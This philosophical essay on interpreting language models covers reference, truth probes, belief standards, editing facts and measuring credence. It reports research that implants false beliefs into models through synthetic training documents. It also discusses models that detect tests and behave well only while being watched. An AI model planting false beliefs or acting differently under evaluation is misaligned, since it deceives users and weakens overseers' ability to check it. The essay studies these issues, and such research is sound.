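Even if better probes could decode any proposition, including its verb and each participant's role, they would still leave out the attitude taken toward it, such as belief or desire. Feng and colleagues describe the decoded propositions as the model's beliefs about a text, but their method has only one kind of output. It cannot distinguish a user who reports that Alice lives in Laos from one who asks the model to suppose that she does for a story, or one who wants the model to arrange for her to live there.

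Work by Steele and colleagues suggests that language models do mark something of this kind. A typical text gave a cup one colour in reality and another in a painting, say blue and green, and then mentioned the cup again. At that last mention, probes could read the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted one with 94%, where guessing would give 25%. Steele and colleagues then looked for a part of the activations, which they call a router, that controls which of the two colours the model gives.

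The router was much the same for different contexts. A small subspace that controlled the answer for one kind of context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be green", also largely worked for others, such as "Alice believes the cup is green" and "Yesterday, the cup was green". It scored between 0.71 and 0.89 in three small models, where a random subspace would score 0 and one trained on the context itself would score 1. So these models seem to keep a fact separate from the context in which it holds, and to mark many kinds of context in a similar way.

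The router distinguishes what is true in a painting, or according to Alice, from what the text presents as real, but this falls short of identifying the model's own attitudes. If a user writes "In reality, the moon is made of cheese", the model may mark that proposition as real within the text without believing it. Steele and colleagues also did not include wanting among their nine contexts, so their results don't show whether "Alice wants the cup to be green" works in the same way.

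Probes for attitudes are also harder to train than probes for colours or countries. The researchers knew where Alice lived because they wrote the text, but to train a probe for what a model wants, they would need examples in which they already knew what it wanted. Chalmers suggests that some units in a sparse autoencoder might encode attitudes, such as uncertainty, but he finds no clear evidence in the published work of units that do this for goals or probabilities.

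A system may have no separate mark that distinguishes a reading from a target. The thermostat's memory has no label that identifies 60 as the reading and 70 as the target. The two numbers differ in what changes them and in how the device acts on the comparison. A probe could find both numbers and correctly identify them as temperatures without showing which one is the target.

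## What facts about the environment add

One electronic thermostat has its sensor in a living room, and an identical thermostat has its sensor in a fish tank. If the air and the water are both at 60 degrees, the two devices store the same number, compare it with the same target and close the same switch. Yet one represents the temperature of the room and the other the temperature of the tank. Nothing in their memories shows which is which, so an interpreter has to find out where the sensors are.

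### Twin Earth and identical networks

Externalism is the view that content depends partly on a system's surroundings. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for it in 1975. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its seas and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before people on either planet knew chemistry, they would have said the same things about the liquid and used it in the same ways. But "water" still referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

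Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend this conclusion against the objection that "water" came to refer to H₂O only once chemists had analysed it. The chemists discovered what water was without changing the word's meaning. Chalmers applies this to attitudes. He believes that there is water in the ocean, but his twin does not, because the twin's belief is about XYZ.

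A familiar flaw in the story is that human bodies are mostly water, so a person and their twin could not be exact duplicates. Neural networks avoid this problem. Suppose developers on the two planets train networks from the same starting weights on identical text. The networks end up with the same weights and have the same activations when asked about the sea. If Putnam is right, one network represents facts about H₂O and the other facts about XYZ, even though no probe could tell the networks apart.

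The same thing can happen without a second planet. Suppose a hospital runs two copies of a network, one connected to Anna's heart monitor and the other to Ben's. For one minute the monitors send identical readings, and both copies enter a state that sets off an alarm for a racing pulse. Each copy's state is about the patient it monitors. If Anna's heart is racing but Ben's is beating normally and his sensor is faulty, Anna's copy is right and Ben's is wrong, although both are doing the same computation.

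Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) conclude in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the way a network arranges its states can help to fix what those states are about only in combination with causal links to the world and a suitable history. They describe an experiment with GPT-3, an older OpenAI model trained only on text. Researchers showed it some colour names paired with codes for amounts of red, green and blue, and it then gave good codes for other names. This suggests that its states for colour words have roughly the same arrangement as the colours. But resemblances like this are too easy to find to settle what the states are about. Five states in a row could match five shades from light to dark, five notes from low to high or five floors of a building.

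They allow a possible exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in how they combine with other expressions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject even this exception in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. An electrical gate that gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high follows the same pattern as "and", but it need not be joining two claims. The pattern expresses "and" only if its inputs are already propositions.

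### Three responses to externalism

Chalmers accepts that externalism makes interpretation harder, and he suggests three ways to deal with this. One is to include environmental facts in the evidence, as his definition of computational interpretation already does. For the hospital's networks, this means recording which monitor is connected to which copy. It is much less clear what to record for a language model, and Chalmers adds that the relevant facts may be unknown, as the composition of water was before modern chemistry.

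Another option is to attribute only narrow content, which depends on a system's internal states alone. Both hospital copies represent that the patient on this monitor has a racing pulse. We can predict from this that both will sound the alarm, but a nurse also needs to know which bed to run to. Chalmers thinks that every mental state has both narrow content and "wide" content, which depends on the environment, and that narrow content will serve many of the purposes of interpretability.

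Chalmers also suggests mixing the two. An interpreter could use environmental facts where they are available and descriptions elsewhere, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". He expects this to lose little explanatory power. That seems right for water, but an example from Mandelkern and Linzen shows how descriptions can go wrong. Luke has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. He texts this to a friend. His message is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. An interpreter who replaced "Peano" with "the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete" would turn Luke's false belief about Peano into a true one about Gödel.

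"The man people call 'Peano'" would be a safer description, but it picks out Peano only because of how other people use the name, which is a fact about Luke's environment. "Around here" has a similar difficulty when the system is a language model, since it could mean near the data centre, the user or the people who wrote the training text.

Goals raise the same issue. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a mouse that learns to search a grid for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. The paper concludes that an agent's internals may not completely encode its goal, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to read goals with a probe. But "something yellow" better predicts where the mouse will go in a grid with a yellow sponge and white cheese, although "cheese" better explains why it learned to search at all. An interpreter who wants to predict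 what an AI system will do in a new environment should therefore usually start with the narrow description.

### Which environment counts

Unlike a thermostat, a language model has more than one environment that matters to its interpretation. Suppose a hospital's chatbot writes "Muhammad's pressure is high." The training text connects "pressure" with blood, weather and deadlines. Human feedback has rewarded accurate answers, which is a reason to judge the chatbot's sentences by whether they are true and not just by whether they sound plausible. The hospital uses the chatbot to summarise patients' records, so "pressure" here means blood pressure. Only the present conversation determines which Muhammad the sentence is about.

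Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed a less demanding account, in which a system can denote whatever object is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the dominant source for "Muhammad" might be the famous boxer, so a model that told some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a good reason not to let the training text alone determine reference. A view that also includes the conversation avoids the objection, because the customer's account would identify the right man.

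The boundary of the system can also be unclear. In a more recent blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that many AI systems now combine a language model with external memory and tools. They ask whether the content belongs to the model, to the whole arrangement at one moment or to a loop that runs over time. If an agent writes "bed 4: no penicillin" in a file and reads it an hour later, the file is part of the model's environment or part of the system's memory, depending on where we draw the boundary.

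### Training history or present use

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply a teleological theory to language models, in which what a state is about depends on what training selected it to do. They distinguish a model's immediate function from its further functions. The immediate function is to predict the next token, and the model succeeds if its prediction matches the text, whether or not the text is true.

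For Coelho Mollo and Millière, the clearest source of functions beyond predicting text is training on human feedback. People rank a model's answers by norms such as truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Internal states that survive this process because they help produce true answers gain the function of carrying information about the world. When the language model later says something false, it fails at one of its functions and so misrepresents the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that training on text prediction alone can give states this function in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps a model predict the next move.

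They conclude that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for connecting a system's states to the world. Attaching a finished language model to a robot is not enough to make the model's states about the robot's surroundings. Training must have selected those states because they carried information that helped the system succeed.

This account faces a difficulty because people reward answers they *think* are true. If everyone who ranked the answers believed that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, training would favour states that carried this mistake. We could interpret these states as failing at their function of tracking who proved what, or as succeeding at a function of tracking what the raters believe. When the raters are right, both interpretations fit the training record equally well.

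A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, bases a system's function on its use instead of its history. It defines a system's "deployment function" as whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, even if its training rewarded only predicting text. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function.

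Engineers' intentions can give a network's components functions even if the engineers don't know what those components do. The abstract's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals had the function of forming plates because that is how they helped it survive. Similarly, a state inside a chatbot could have the function of carrying information about drug doses without any engineer knowing that the state exists.

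Both accounts allow for error. According to the abstract, deployment functions are also more relevant to what interpretability researchers usually want to explain, which is how a model performs, or fails, at the tasks people use it for now. This is plausible for ordinary faults. When a novelist asks a chatbot for a detective story and it invents a London street, nobody would say it has made a mistake about London, whatever its training rewarded.

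The proposal works less well for states that nobody wanted. Suppose training happened to reward a chatbot for behaving differently during tests, and one of its states now tracks whether it is being tested. This state contributes to nothing that people use the chatbot for, so it has no deployment function and, on this account, no content. Yet a safety researcher would want to find such a state, and could use an account based on training history to determine what it is about. An interpreter may therefore need deployment functions to identify when a system is failing its users, and training history to identify what it has learned that its users never asked for.

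### Whether text-trained models inherit reference

There is a simpler argument that a model trained only on text cannot refer to anything, because it has access only to the forms of words, and form does not determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the words in the training text already have histories that connect them with things. They compare Luke's text message, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", with an identical-looking trail that ants happen to leave in the sand. The ants have said nothing. Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, but he has said something about him because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

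Such borrowing is common. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they still refer to beeches when they say "beech", because they leave it to experts to say which trees those are. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about enriched uranium, which most people can think about without ever having been near it. So a model's lack of contact with Peano, beeches and uranium does not by itself prevent its words from referring to them. Mandelkern and Linzen think the answer depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community, as Luke does and the ants do not. They are unconvinced by the usual arguments that it doesn't belong, but they leave the matter open.

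Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the model doesn't qualify, because borrowing a word requires an intention. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. That person got the word from the community but isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Intentions also determine which meaning an ambiguous word has when someone uses it. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge her statement false, so her intention must have fixed what "bat" meant.

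Mandelkern and Linzen agree that some intention may be necessary, but only a slight, implicit intention to use words as the community does, such as a small child has. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept implicit intentions, and hold that a speaker intends to communicate a thought if having that thought explains the speaker's words. They deny that language models have even implicit intentions, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment.

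This last claim is true only of the vector that enters the first layer. After a few layers of attention, "bat" has different vectors in a sentence about caves and in one about cricket. If the account of implicit intention is right, experiments like those of Feng and colleagues can partly settle whether a model has such an intention. In their experiments, changing the links between names and countries changed the model's answers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still ask what makes the changed state about the country Laos and not just about the token "Laos", and one answer is the model's training history.

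This dispute matters less to an interpreter than one might expect. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's *words* refer, and they set aside whether the model itself does. If the words do refer, a chatbot's sentence containing the name "Peano" is about Peano, but this doesn't show that the chatbot believes the sentence.

### Behaviour as a test

The environment also provides a way to check attributions. Researchers commonly find a promising internal state, compare it with a list of features that beliefs, desires or intentions should have, and attribute the attitude if enough features match. Friedman and Duede object that other kinds of state can match the same list. A state that looks like a belief might be something the system merely accepts for the task at hand, and one that looks like a wavering intention might be part of a sensible fallback plan. To tell these apart, researchers have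 to watch what the system does as its circumstances change.

Friedman and Duede compare this with an argument about brains that the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues made in 2017. Someone who studied an ostrich feather on its own would be unlikely to discover that flight exists. It is better to start by watching birds fly, notice that they flap their wings to do it, and then ask what feathers contribute.

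A second example comes from fish that find objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field. When two of them meet, each adjusts its field to avoid interfering with the other's. Researchers had studied this adjustment by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that signals covering the whole body are mostly communication, and that prey produce signals covering a much smaller area. When they applied signals to a small area, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

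For a language model, Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as the environment, and they propose four things to vary. Here is how each might apply to a chatbot whose user has mentioned a nut allergy:

| What researchers vary | Example |
|---|---|
| The model's weights or standing instructions | Instruct the chatbot to take orders for a restaurant |
| The prompt | Ask for a recipe, then for a gift idea, then for a list of the user's allergies |
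| The tools it can use | Let it order groceries, and see whether it buys almond milk |
| The earlier conversation | Add fifty pages after the allergy comes up, or have the user explain that it is really their brother's |

They also want the tests to be severe, meaning that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail them. Asking the chatbot for a soup recipe is a weak test of whether it is taking the allergy into account, because most soups contain no nuts. Asking for baklava is a much better test, because baklava is usually made with nuts.

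Unlike the other variations, changing the weights changes the system rather than its surroundings. If a retrained chatbot starts recommending baklava, it may have lost an attitude that the original had. Comparing the two can show how training affects behaviour, but it doesn't test what the original represented.

### Correction or replacement

The argument is convincing as a correction, and computational interpretation can accommodate it. Inputs, outputs and history are already among the computational facts, so observing more behaviour in more contexts adds evidence of the same kind. The best internal studies also measure behaviour. Li and colleagues tested their edits to the Othello network by checking which moves it then predicted. They did not vary the task, however, and Friedman and Duede are right that conclusions about attitudes require this.

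The electric fish research also supports combining methods. Researchers learned which signals to apply by watching the hunt, but they still had to look inside the fish to find the filter.

In places, however, Friedman and Duede go further and suggest that scientists can answer many of the most pressing questions about language models, such as when to trust them, while largely setting aside whether the models have mental states. They describe a 2025 experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and then had them choose, for example, between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models debated or read about the issue, both their stated views and their choices often shifted. As Friedman and Duede say, one can report this result without claiming that the models believe anything, and it is useful to anyone who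 deploys a chatbot for long conversations. But behavioural analysis used in this way replaces interpretation, because it does not attribute attitudes.

Behaviour alone can be misleading, because a system that can recognise a test may behave well only while the test lasts, a possibility that Friedman and Duede mention. A test that such a system would pass regardless of how it behaves elsewhere is not severe. Researchers may have to look at the system's internal states to find out whether it has recognised the test.

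The other weakness is that results from one context may not hold in another. Friedman and Duede accept this and regard the resulting slow, cautious progress as a virtue. But people attribute attitudes largely to predict what someone will do in situations nobody has observed. If a chatbot has avoided nuts in recipes, gifts and grocery orders, that is some reason to expect it to avoid them when it books a restaurant. The reason is stronger if researchers have found that one internal state, which they can switch off, was responsible in all three cases.

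## Attributing beliefs to a neural network

Suppose researchers find one internal state that stops a chatbot from including nuts in recipes, gifts and grocery orders. The state might be a belief that the user has an allergy, or it might just be a habit of avoiding the word "nuts". To tell which, an interpreter needs a list of what a belief has to do and a test for each item.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) looked for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false (or as more or less likely) and affects what the model writes. They set four conditions for calling such a state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees, and the better a state meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

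### Four conditions and their tests

*Accuracy* requires that the decoded beliefs be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to do well. This can be tested by running a probe on settled claims, such as that Paris is in France, and counting the errors. Claims about free will are unsuitable because nobody can check the answers. The condition resembles Lewis's principle of Charity, but Lewis asked what Karl could reasonably believe given his life, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein require the beliefs to be mostly true. They argue that truth is easier to check than reasonableness, and that true beliefs would better explain why a model succeeds.

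On settled claims, though, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A probe that detects one of these will score as well on those claims as a probe that detects truth. Quine described the same problem in translation, where a linguist can't tell from speakers' behavior whether a word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part".

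*Coherence* requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a high score, it should give "Paris is not in France" a low one, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same score as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Degrees of belief should also obey the rules of probability. A researcher can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model's credences in the two should add up to 1. Coherence is also too weak on its own, because a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe would be fairly coherent too.

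*Uniformity* requires one method of decoding to work across subjects. Researchers can test this by, for example, training a probe on sentences about cities and trying it on sentences about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit they include this condition partly for convenience. A network might track truth differently for every subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read its belief on a new subject without already knowing the answer.

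*Use* requires the model to rely on the state as it would on a belief, and researchers test for this by intervening on the model's activations. In their example, a model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of Use. The test is harder to apply than Harding's similar condition for grammar, because what someone does with a belief depends on what they want. For example, a model that aims to deceive needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but it will write different things.

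### Truth probes in 2023 and 2024

The early experiments on truth probes used models that are now long outdated, but they are still worth following because each one failed, or partly failed, a test that the one before had not faced.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small classifier to tell true sentences from false ones by a model's activations, and it did impressively well. Their method relied on accuracy alone, and their sentences, such as "Penguins can fly", contained no negations. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann added some, such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the classifier had been trained on other negated sentences. They also found that a method by Collin Burns and colleagues was fragile. It used no labels and relied on coherence alone, requiring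 only that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found evidence of a linear "truth direction", meaning that a weighted sum of activations separated true statements from false ones across several topics and sentence structures. To test Use as well, they asked a model whether a statement was true, shifted its activations along the direction, and measured the change in the probabilities of "True" and "False". However, the best direction for statements such as "Paris is in France" sometimes differed from the best direction for their negations. In a comment under the blog post *How well do truth probes generalise?*, one of the two researchers reported that probes generalised better in larger versions of Llama 2.

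Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the trouble with negation by finding two directions instead of one. Let *t* be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Roughly, a sentence's activations are

average + *t*G + *tp*P

where G is a general truth direction and P is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. A linear probe responds to G with some strength *g* and to P with some strength *h*, so its score is

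*gt* + *htp* = *t*(*g* + *hp*)

On affirmative sentences the score is *t*(*g* + *h*), and on negated ones it is *t*(*g* − *h*). If the training sentences are all affirmative, only the sum of *g* and *h* matters, so *h* can be larger than *g*. If it is, the probe will classify every negated sentence backwards. Once researchers have found both directions, they can keep G and discard P. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the resulting classifier, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, was 94% accurate on a test set of clear truths and lies.

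### What later tests found

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated this kind of probing at every layer of four small models (2 to 9 billion weights). They scored each probe by the chance that it ranked a random true sentence above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every false sentence ranked above every true one. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" scored nearly 1 on other sentences of that form and about 0 on their negations. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers G accounted for more than P, and the same kind of probe also worked well on negated sentences.

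So the two directions look like a stage in processing, at least in this model. Some of the early failures may also have occurred only because researchers probed a layer before the model had combined the "not" with the rest of the sentence.

Other failures persisted in later layers. One task used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on these sentences scored 0.82 on them, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. In arithmetic, a probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

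This counts against Uniformity, but it is weaker evidence that the models lack beliefs. Someone who glances at "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" without working it out has no belief about whether it is right, and a model that merely processes the equation may not have one either. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the models' own answers, which might have settled the point. They did find that it matters whether a model is asked to judge. When they put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual sentence, the best direction for truth was almost unrelated to the one they found without the question. Instructions of this kind also helped probes to transfer. A probe trained on two-operation arithmetic scored 0.96 on simple facts with the instructions, but transferred only weakly without them.

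Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions together. They trained linear probes on two kinds of activation, the main stream of vectors that passes from layer to layer and the outputs of single attention heads. Large models did well on Accuracy. They also met the Use condition, since moving the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate across the models, and Uniformity held when the probes were trained on varied data. Results were especially encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, a version of the view that a state is a belief because of what it does.

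This is the most direct evidence so far that one kind of state can partly meet all four conditions, but two of the results need careful interpretation. Training a probe on varied data makes Uniformity easier to achieve, but Uniformity is valuable because it would let the probe read beliefs on subjects outside its training data. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, 2025) studied two open models and could only partly confirm earlier findings, because probes still had difficulty with statements that language models had generated. To satisfy Use, a change in behaviour has to be the one that a different belief would produce. A direction that only made a model more likely to write "True" would change its answers to true-or-false questions without changing its beliefs. The umbrella question is a better test, since neither "umbrella" nor "newspaper" means "true".

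### Editing a single fact

If a belief is a state inside a network, it should be possible to find it and change it. Kevin Meng and colleagues made a well-known early attempt in 2022. They looked for facts using causal tracing, which runs the network three times. On the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and predicts "Seattle". On the second, the researchers add noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model no longer predicts "Seattle". On the third, they keep the noise but restore a single activation from the first run. If the model predicts "Seattle" again, that activation carries information the model needs for the answer. The most important activations were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. Meng and colleagues then made a small change to the weights in those layers so that the model predicted a different city for the same name.

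The results looked like changes of belief because an edited model often gave the new answer when the question was reworded. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, cites related work by Meng and colleagues as evidence that a model recalls and uses facts it has encoded across prompts.

Later tests checked more than whether an edit held up under rewording. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a newer editing method called AlphaEdit, which takes a subject and replaces one object with another. To make Llama 3.3 70B believe that cakes bake best at 450°F, for example, it replaces "350F" with "450F" in "The optimal temperature for cake baking is 350F". Since one sentence is not much to base a belief on, Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim was true, broke them into single sentences and edited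 in every one. The method still performed poorly on all their measures, often implanting one aspect or consequence of the claim without the rest.

The form of the edit probably explains much of this, since it changes only what follows when a certain subject comes up in a certain kind of sentence. Someone who really believed the 450°F figure would also write different code for a smart oven and expect bakeries to spend more on repairs, but a model may reach conclusions about these things through computations that don't involve the edited words. Causal tracing has a similar limit because it shows where information passes on the way to one answer, and other answers may draw on the same fact from elsewhere in the network.

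### Facts implanted by training

Slocum and colleagues had more success with training. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that supported a false claim. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama on the combined set. For comparison, they also wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and kept the one that worked best.

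The 24 false claims tested varied in plausibility. The most plausible concerned events after the end of the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others concerned earlier events, such as a golfer turning down a move to a new league. Technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air, were harder to implant, as were blatant ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

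Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth by three criteria. *Generality* is whether the model uses the claim where it is only indirectly relevant. A model with the cake claim had to program an oven, describe safety rules for a bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. *Robustness* is whether the model maintains the claim when challenged. They told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. A language model judged the answers for these two criteria, leaving out any that were unclear. The third criterion is whether the model's *internal representations* of the claim resemble those of truths it learned normally.

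Both the documents and the prompts gave the claims generality, except for the blatant falsehoods. In one case, a false law of gravity affected the model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Only the documents made the claims robust. When challenged, the prompted model often abandoned its claim, while the trained model usually kept its claim and sometimes tried to persuade the challenger. Extra reasoning also made almost no difference when Slocum and colleagues trained a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, on six of the claims and had it generate up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering. One response on the cake claim included the common advice of 350°F but settled on 450°F.

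Robustness is an odd measure of belief, because a good argument *should* change a belief, and a model that no argument can move might just be reciting the claim. Recitation is unlikely here because the trained models also passed the tests of generality, which did not mention the claim.

The internal evidence was mixed. A standard truth probe, trained on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. It did the same for the prompted models, even though they gave up their claims under pressure. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts it had already learned. They then classified each of the 60 with a probe trained on the other 59. The probe classified every prompted falsehood as false, along with most of those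 implanted by training. It classified as true all the false events dated after the end of the training data and three of the five dated before it, which suggests that the model represented these much as it represented real knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues point out that a model may believe a claim even if a probe can distinguish it from true ones. Their probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical situations, which suggests something short of belief. But it also relied on how normal a text seemed, so it may have been detecting the style of the generated documents, which used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do.

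### Credence

A yes-or-no mark of truth could not represent the umbrella agent's credence in rain, which was either 0.8 or 0.2. Researchers often assign credences to language models, and in a 2024 paper on this practice, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argued that researchers generally mean such claims literally. They thought it plausible but unproven that the models have credences, and doubted that the usual ways of measuring them would be reliable even if they do.

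A researcher can measure a model's confidence by the probability it gives to a word, but this probability also depends on phrasing. A model asked where the Eiffel Tower is may divide its probability among "Paris", "The" and "In" even if it has no doubt about the city. Another method is to ask the question many times and count the answers, but the count depends on "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is. A model that answers "rain" four times as often as "dry" at the normal temperature will answer it 16 times as often at half that temperature and twice as often at double. We would not say that its belief about the weather had changed with the temperature. A researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but the model may then be imitating how confident people usually sound.

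Word probabilities are better evidence of a network's beliefs when the question is about the next word. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes experiments in which Llama 3.2 1B read a long list of random whole numbers and predicted the next one. Its probabilities showed what it had learned about the source of the numbers. As one property of the source varied, the model's activations moved along a curve, so a probe designed for credences that lie on a straight line might measure them incorrectly.

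With people, economists get round these problems by paying for accuracy. Under the Brier score, someone who announces a credence of *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. If their real credence is *c*, they expect to receive

*c*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *c*)(1 − *x*²)

which is greatest when *x* = *c*, so honesty pays best. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it if it could.

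Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, avoid relying on any single answer. They treat credence as a hidden number, *z*, and ask whether it predicts many different answers at once. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will give the higher result. For every case, each model gave 16 answers. Three were judgements of probability, and the other 13 were decisions, such as whether to test the patient. Smolin and Wilder assumed that

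log-odds of acting = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*

with *b* positive, so that a higher credence always makes action more likely. They estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

For the most capable models, the predictions correctly ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable. The best models' stated probabilities were also good evidence of *z*, with over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This partly answers Keeling and Street's doubts about asking models, though only for recent models and questions of this kind.

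The study also bears on the umbrella agent. Smolin and Wilder gave the models decisions with stated payoffs, such as a bet that wins *r* points if an event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. A model with credence *z* that values the payoffs as stated should accept when *rz* > 1 − *z*, or *z* > 1/(*r* + 1). For *r* = 2, the threshold is a credence of one third. Suppose a model is like the agent with a credence of 0.2 that cares 16 times as much about what happens in the rain. It will accept the same bet on rain when 32*z* > 1 − *z*, which is at any credence above about 3%. If it also reports its credences accurately, its decisions will not match its reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plotted. Its estimated thresholds were close to the stated ones, whether the decision was framed as a bet, a penalty for errors or a target probability.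 That favours the ordinary reading, on which the model's number is only a credence. Weaker models often demanded a higher credence when the decision was framed as a bet.

These results all concern single decisions about yes-or-no questions, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models believe anything. They also found that a model's credences can differ between runs. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reason about a case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So when a model has to think something through, its credence depends partly on its reasoning in that conversation and cannot be determined from the weights alone.

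### Belief or acceptance

A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent and build a case on it without believing it. Philosophers use "acceptance" for this policy of treating a claim as true for some purpose. Acceptance guides reasoning and action as belief does, but only for that purpose, so the lawyer would not rely on the client's innocence outside the case.

Much of what a chatbot does would look the same whether it believed a claim or only went along with it, as a lawyer might for a client. If a prompt states that cakes bake at 450°F, the model may use the claim without believing it. The prompted models in Slocum and colleagues' study seem to have done this, since they used the claim in many tasks but often dropped it when asked what they really thought. The study's standard truth probe did not distinguish this behavior from belief. Truth probes in general seem to respond to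 what a text takes for granted, and Poulis and colleagues cite work in which adding a premise before a statement could change how a probe classified it. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares probes across different instructions, which is a promising design for this problem. But it trains them to predict the true-or-false answer that the model has been told to give, and a probe could do that equally well whether or not the model believed the answer.

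The models trained on documents are harder to interpret as merely accepting a claim, because most of the claims survived challenges that removed the obvious purpose for accepting them. Acceptance is also a less plausible general account when a model resists what its user says. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested how 16 models responded to beliefs that users expressed, and found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions tended to follow the context less.

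### One set of beliefs or several

The model may also believe what it says, but only in some contexts. David Lewis recalled that when he lived in Princeton, he used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on each belief in some situations, and he didn't notice the conflict because he never used all three at once. Philosophers call beliefs like these fragmented.

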